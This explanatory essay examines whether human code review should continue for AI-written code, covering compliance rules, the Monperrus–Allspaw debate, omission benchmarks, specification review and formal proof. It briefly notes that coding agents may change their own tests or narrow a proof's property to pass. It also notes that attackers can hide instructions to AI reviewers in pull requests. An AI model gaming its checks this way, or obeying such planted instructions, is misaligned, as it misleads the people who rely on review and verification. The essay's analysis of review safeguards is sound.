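Lopopolo writes that at OpenAI "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", so the team has few checks that can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code.

The wait for a reviewer does have some use. During it, slow tests can finish, colleagues can object, and problems with an earlier change can appear before a similar one is merged. A fast-merging system can still let the tests finish by holding each change until they do. That adds minutes or hours, which is still shorter than many waits for a person.

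Colleagues can object only if the company deliberately delays changes and somebody reads them during the delay. RADAR has such a delay for automated changes, but Adams and colleagues don't report how long it lasts or how often anyone rejects a change. The highest daily cap allows a runbook 2,000 changes, and one person would need 33 hours to glance at each for a minute.

The chance to object before a merge may matter more than it used to. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of developers said that authors discuss designs with them in advance less than they did before AI-assisted programming, and 20% disagreed. If a team has skipped that discussion, the pull request may be a colleague's first chance to point out that the whole approach is wrong. If the team merges the change immediately, other code may already depend on it by the time the colleague objects.

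Limiting the number of merges protects users from a repeated mistake better than delaying every change by the same amount, which gives no early warning. Suppose RADAR merges 2,000 changes a day from one runbook at a steady rate, all with the same defect, and the first failure appears three hours after the first merge. By then RADAR has merged about 250 of them, whether each one waited an hour or a day beforehand. With a cap of 10 a day, it has merged only one or two, and Meta can stop the runbook before the rest go in.

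A company can also have a person review a change after the merge, as Meta does for some changes written by people. This is too late to keep a defect out of the shared code, but it can still protect most users if the release is slow enough. In the shop example, a colleague who read the change within ten hours could stop it while it was reaching only 1% of customers.

### Rules that require a person's approval

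Stanford Law School argues that existing regulation isn't ready for software whose code nobody reads. Some rules already cover part of the problem, but they differ on whether a person must read the code, approve its release, or both.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, but it allows reviews to use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". An AI reviewer could therefore meet this requirement if the company corrects the problems the reviewer finds.

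The standard requires a second person only if the company chooses manual review. Changes must then be reviewed by "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding. Management must also approve the change, and the approver can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a change can involve three people. The requirement doesn't specify whether the author of an agent's code is the agent or the person who gave it the task.

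Under a separate requirement, every change to a live payment system needs "Documented change approval by authorized parties". Companies must also separate people's roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. This is partly to prevent fraud, since two people would have to cooperate to hide something.

An AI reviewer probably can't give that approval. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* advises against using AI for "management-level authorization or approvals", because an AI system can't accept responsibility. It also advises against automating the whole process of creating and deploying software. This guidance isn't binding, and it leaves a company free to let AI review the code as long as a person approves the release. That person doesn't necessarily have to read the code, so a team like StrongDM's might comply if someone with the right authority approved each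 release after looking at the scenario results.

The council also allows a responsible person to approve some security updates as a group if the risk is low enough. Meta similarly approves a codemod once and accepts all its changes. It is less clear whether an assessor would accept group approval for ordinary changes to payment software.

Code that affects a company's accounts comes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The act doesn't prescribe code review, but auditors examine how companies change the systems involved. The *SOX Compliance Testing Guide* from HelpMeTest, which sells testing software, says that every change must be "Reviewed by someone other than the developer" and that auditors check that developers can't release their own code. The guide is a vendor's summary of the requirements, and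 it doesn't settle whether an AI system could count as "someone".

*Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, suggests that using an AI reviewer here would be possible but demanding. It explains that COSO, an organization whose advice on internal controls many companies follow, considers a company to be "relying" on AI when its managers use the system's output in a control without adequately checking it, for example by approving an accounting entry only because the AI matched it to a document. A manager who approved a code change only because an AI reviewer had passed it would presumably also be relying on AI. BDO doesn't rule this out, but says that controls over the computer systems then become much more important. Meta avoids the question by keeping this code out of RADAR.

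OWASP takes a firmer position: "Require explicit developer approval before merging any AI-generated code." The developer must have reviewed and understood the change, and OWASP explicitly rejects AI approval as a substitute, so StrongDM's way of working could not meet this rule. But the developer who gave the agent its task can approve the result alone, much as LLVM and the Linux kernel hold the contributor responsible. The advice is also voluntary unless a company or customer adopts it.

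The British government's environment department, Defra, asks for more. It calls human review of AI-generated code essential and wants a person to approve any AI output before it can trigger a merge. Its guidance also says, "For security-critical paths, a second reviewer is required." An AI reviewer could assist the human reviewer but not replace them, and a developer working alone with an agent couldn't satisfy the rule for security-critical code.

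## The dispute over keeping human review

Developers disagree about whether reading the code is worth a person's time, and rules that require a person's approval don't settle the question. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one developer who still reviews every line and another who no longer reads much code, preferring to watch the agent work and step in when necessary.

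*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), published in June, argues that most human review should stop. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, wants coding agents to check every change before it is merged. People would review a change only when an agent reports that it is unsure or when the change is risky enough.

### The case for ending human review

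Monperrus starts from the purposes Microsoft's programmers gave for review, which include finding defects, keeping a common style, spreading knowledge and making the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve all of these at least as well as people, at lower cost. An agent can search the whole project, run the tests, and explain the change to anyone who asks.

The paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence on AI reviewers comes from two old papers. One, from 2022, describes CodeReviewer, a model trained to write review comments, and predates today's coding agents. The other is a 2023 paper called "Automated code review in practice". *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a paper with that title under a different author and conference, so the reference may be wrong.

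Monperrus also points out that by late 2025 the best agents resolved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. But the benchmark gives agents a description of each problem, so it doesn't measure how well they find problems nobody has noticed. Some wrong fixes also count as successes. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, although some of the stricter tests may require more than the issue asked for.

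Newer results support him better than his own sources do, at least on finding defects. The strongest AI reviewers now find a larger share of known defects than careful people do in experiments, though the samples differ. But they still accept many wrong changes. Pereira and colleagues, whose best systems found about a third of the known defects, concluded that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. Newer models outperform those systems, so that advice also needs newer evidence.

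Monperrus next argues that human review of agents' code gives only the appearance of assurance. He says an agent can write hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error, and a reviewer will approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. His source is the Microsoft talk from 2015, when agents weren't submitting code. Better evidence now exists. Many approvals at the company that set out to double its output came without comment, and reviewers told Newman and colleagues that they review less thoroughly than they want to.

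This is good evidence that many human reviews are weak, but it doesn't show that AI reviews are stronger. A fair test would give people and AI reviewers the same agent-written changes, with known defects, and count what each group found. Even a hurried human review can catch defects that an AI review missed. If an AI reviewer misses 40 defects and a human reviewer catches a fifth of them, 8 fewer reach users.

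Monperrus writes that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He cites the Google study, though it found an average of 3.2 hours, or 8% of a 40-hour week. The median of six to ten hours in Newman and colleagues' survey would be 15% to 25%, so review may now take more time than he thought. Monperrus concludes that people already find too few additional defects to justify the time.

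Whether that is true depends on the change. If an AI reviewer has already checked it, and only defects count, a human review pays for itself when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change still has a defect, d is the chance that the person catches it, L is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of the review. If p is 4%, d is 25% and the review takes half an hour, L has to exceed 50 hours of work for the review to be worthwhile. A misaligned button costs far less than that, while wrong refunds to thousands of customers could cost far more. If better AI reviewers halve p, the threshold rises to 100 hours. The value of human review should fall as AI improves, as Monperrus says, but he gives no figures for p, d or L, so he can't show that routine changes already fall below the threshold.

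Monperrus's conclusion is also narrower than his title. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code where a named person must answer for the decision, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is hard to apply because someone has to realize that a requirement is missing before sending the change to a person. If only the accounts department knows that gift-card refunds follow different rules, an agent may find nothing unusual in the refund code.

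He acknowledges two other weaknesses. A model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up, so he suggests requiring several agents to agree. Agreement helps less when the agents miss the same defects, as models from different companies often do. An attacker can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a PR, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

### What a colleague contributes besides finding defects

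John Allspaw, of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, replied in August with *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (Allspaw, 2026). He accuses Monperrus of accepting the "substitution myth", the belief that a person is redundant if their work can be divided into functions and a machine can perform each one. He thinks this belief overlooks how people combine those functions and adapt to events that nobody planned for.

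His examples are more useful than the label because they can be compared with what an agent could do instead. Few of these abilities have been measured, so the middle column below lists what seems feasible with current tools.

| What a colleague contributes | What an agent could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about unclear code | A warning that the code is complicated | Proof that a person can follow it |
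| Doubt about whether the change is needed | The question, if it can read the original request | Authority to decide what the team should build |
| Closer attention to some authors' work | A risk score based on past failures | A colleague's knowledge of what the author finds hard |
| Knowledge of recent incidents and plans | Anything written down where the agent can read it | Agreements that nobody recorded |
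| A conversation that teaches both people | An explanation of the change | A second person who understands it |
| Responsibility for the approval | A record of what it checked | Someone who bears the consequences |

Allspaw writes that when an experienced engineer can't follow a change, the confusion itself is what the review has found. The newsletter Musings on computer systems argues for taking that confusion seriously because later engineers will probably struggle with the same code. An AI reviewer may fluently explain code that would confuse a person. If agents make nearly all future changes, human confusion will matter less, at least until something fails and a person has to work out why.

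Reviewers question whether a change is right for the project. Among the agent PRs that Nachuma and Zibran read, disagreement about design was a much more common reason for rejection than faulty code. An agent can raise such an objection, but the team still has to decide whether it agrees.

It has become harder for human reviewers, too, to adjust how closely they check code based on who wrote it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that colleagues can learn a person's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's abilities are uneven and its output varies. Knowing that a colleague is careful with payments doesn't help a reviewer much if an agent wrote the payment code.

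Shared understanding is the hardest part of review to replace, because an agent can't understand a system on a person's behalf. The programmer and blogger ezyang (2025) describes commenting on AI-written code that was needlessly defensive, meaning it guarded against problems that can't occur. A coding agent could fix the code from those comments, but the reviewer also wants the person running the agent to agree about when defensive code is necessary, so that future changes don't need the same comment.

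Monperrus admits that teams could lose these informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. The loss may cause practical problems. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. The participants lost most of their initial advantage when they later had to extend the code without an agent. The experiment studied people writing code, so it doesn't show how much a reviewer learns from reading someone else's.

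Part of Allspaw's point about responsibility is that people review more earnestly when they know they will have to answer for the approval. Engineers describe feeling this effect. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), accountability between colleagues worked like a social contract, while engineers using an AI reviewer felt answerable mainly to their own standards. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected human review to continue because tools can't bear responsibility.

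But a reviewer's name on an approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer read the change, as the many approvals without comment suggest. Responsibility can also rest with the person who submits the change instead of a second reader, as it does in LLVM and the Linux kernel. This keeps someone accountable but gives up the check by a person who didn't write the request.

### Noticing what is missing

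Allspaw also says that experienced engineers easily notice what a change leaves out, such as error handling that nobody updated, but that language models are poor at this. Researchers have measured the ability to notice such omissions.

He links to *AbsenceBench*, a benchmark by Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025). They removed about a tenth of the lines from documents, gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. On pull requests, the best of 14 models scored only 40% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Three of the models did much better at finding inserted lines, scoring at least 86%. The researchers suspect that a language model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, cannot focus on text that is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably.

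This is weak evidence about today's AI reviewers, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and an agent can find deleted lines by running an ordinary file-comparison program. But a reviewer usually has no complete version to compare with, which makes the task harder in that respect. For example, nobody at OpenSSL had a copy of the heartbeat code that included the missing check.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing this problem in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real software issues and found that 76 of the 101 failures were omissions. In one case, the agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false. It added a check and a test, and the change looked complete, but the program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

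AI reviewers that saw only the changed lines missed most such omissions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine incomplete fixes in one set. In 15 artificial cases where the researchers had deleted part of a correct fix, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions and Llama caught 7%. When told what was missing, both caught 100%. The reviewers could therefore confirm an omission but had difficulty thinking of it themselves. These models are much older than the strongest current ones.

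An agent does better if it has a systematic way to search. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 known web application flaws that let users see or do something they shouldn't, usually because a permission check was missing or wrong. An agent that could explore freely found three. It used an average of 59 of the 200 steps allowed, and usually stopped because it judged the search complete.

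The researchers then had the same model list every route, or type of request, that the application accepts. For each one, it had to state what the code should guarantee and look for a request that would break the guarantee. This method found 19 of the 30 flaws but produced about 77 reports per application. An AI check confirmed roughly half of the reports, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. The researchers also tested eight applications five times each and got inconsistent verdicts on two of them, which contradicts Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

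Allspaw is right that AI reviewers have trouble with omissions, but how much trouble depends heavily on how people use them. The strongest recent models find most known memory errors, many of which are missing checks. Allspaw also overestimates human reviewers. An expert missed the Heartbleed bug, and when developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment had no warning, fewer than 59% of them found an unchecked input. No study cited here compares people with the newest models on the same omissions.

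### Whether review was ever the right tool

Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, worries less about missed defects than about the other purposes of review. In *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), he argues that review spreads knowledge, builds shared ownership of the code, and shows junior engineers how experienced ones think. A company that automates review because AI finds defects could lose these benefits without noticing.

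Houck thinks teams caused much of the overload themselves. Researchers had long recommended small changes with clear descriptions, but in a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. He would fix these habits first, then let AI handle routine checks so that people have time for judgement. He cites Meta's RADAR as a careful attempt at this, and notes that its developers warn that knowledge sharing could suffer as automation grows. He thinks asking people to review more won't work, because developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on it.

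Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had debated Houck on a panel and answered him in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She accepts his list of benefits but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to pursue them. She argues that developers should compare designs before building one and program in pairs to learn from each other. In her view, teams can turn important design rules into automatic checks, and a person should read the code only in exceptional cases, such as a change to a security boundary or one the team feels unsure about.

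Laycock and Monperrus both expect mandatory review to become a bottleneck, but Laycock doesn't want an AI to replace the colleague who reviews the code. She thinks this would automate a ceremony without asking what it was for. She writes, "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs."

Coding agents reduce the extra time her alternative requires. If a programmer needs four hours to write a change by hand, a partner adds another four hours, compared with perhaps half an hour for a review. If an agent writes the code and the programmer spends 40 minutes directing and checking it, a partner adds only 40 minutes. But two people still have to be free at the same time, which was one of the problems with inspection meetings. They may also both miss a mistake that a fresh reader would have caught.

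Teams show little sign of moving these conversations earlier on their own. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers agreed than disagreed that advance discussion of designs had declined. A company could therefore follow Laycock's advice to drop review but never schedule the pairing and design sessions. Houck's approach is safer in this respect, because it keeps a conversation that already takes place. He also points to RADAR's low revert and incident rates, but neither he nor Laycock compares the two approaches, so their exchange doesn't show which one lets fewer defects through.

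Kent Beck, whose development method, Extreme Programming, popularized pairing, agrees with Laycock that pairing is better. But in *Party of One for Code Review!* (Beck) he describes working alone with an AI, with no colleague to pair with or review his code. He sees two remaining uses for review: checking whether the code does what he asked for, and noticing when the program's structure is becoming too tangled for him or the AI to change safely.

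For both checks, Beck is trying an AI reviewer from CodeRabbit, which sponsors his newsletter. He calls it better than nothing but misses having someone who pushes back. The first check compares the code with his request, so it won't catch a mistake in the request itself.

### Reviewing the specification instead

Some developers want people to review a specification, which describes what the program should do, and leave the code to agents. Eisele (2026) says in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that a specification must be detailed enough to make correctness checkable. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* proposes that people approve plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line changes. Aviator sells developer tools and is promoting its own approach.

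Reviewing the rules instead of the code could save a lot of time. At 200 lines an hour, 500 lines of code take two and a half hours to review, while a page of refund rules takes a few minutes. Someone from the accounts department could also check the rules without knowing how to program, and might notice that they don't mention gift cards.

A coding agent still has to turn the approved page into correct code. People rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their programs, because compilers follow precise rules. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that coding agents, unlike compilers, guess at whatever the specification leaves open and may change their own tests. If the specification requires a refund of "the price" of an item, one agent may refund the discounted price and another the full price.

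Tests could catch this, but commenters on Aviator's proposal objected that an agent which writes both the code and the tests only moves the problem from the code to the tests. Generated tests are also unreliable evidence that code is correct. Guo and colleagues had a model write tests from descriptions of software issues and kept only those that failed on the original code. Proposed fixes that failed such a test were faulty 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time.

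Models can also write tests that are too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models that recognized correct programs fairly well wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of them. The models had added requirements that weren't in the specification. Most of the models were open models that answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped one newer model considerably but not another.

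A team can discard any test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. In the experiment, this reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it also eliminated most of the suites. The method requires a correct program, which a team usually doesn't have for a new feature.

Reviewers of AI-written specifications face the same difficulty as code reviewers, because a missing rule leaves nothing on the page to question. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to find them. The models noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. People may do better, but a reviewer could reduce the risk of overlooking a missing rule by writing down the important cases before reading the AI's version.

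### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can show that code meets a specification for every possible input, which tests can't do. The team states the required property in a formal language. For refunds, it might be:

for every order o, refund(o) = amount paid for o

A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The proof covers every possible order, including combinations nobody thought of, whereas tests cover only the orders they include. A proof that a server never reads beyond the message it received would have ruled out Heartbleed.

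Machine-checked proof is attractive for code from agents because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Guo and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1996 and 1997 on proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer can check. A reviewer then needs to read only the property being proved and the assumptions behind it, however long the code is.

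Those parts can still be wrong. If company policy is to keep the gift-wrapping fee, the formula above is mistaken, and the checker will accept code that refunds too much. The proof may also assume that the payment provider reports amounts in the right currency, which may not be true. The proof covers only the stated properties, so code that refunds every order correctly could still send customers' addresses to the wrong company. An agent that can edit the property may also narrow it to something easier to prove, such as correct refunds on orders without a discount.

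Some of these choices can't come from the code. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a web page that shows any invoice to any logged-in user. The page has a serious security flaw if invoices are private, but the same code is correct if the application treats them as shared documents. A proof can establish that the program follows either rule, but someone who knows what the customers were promised has to choose between them.
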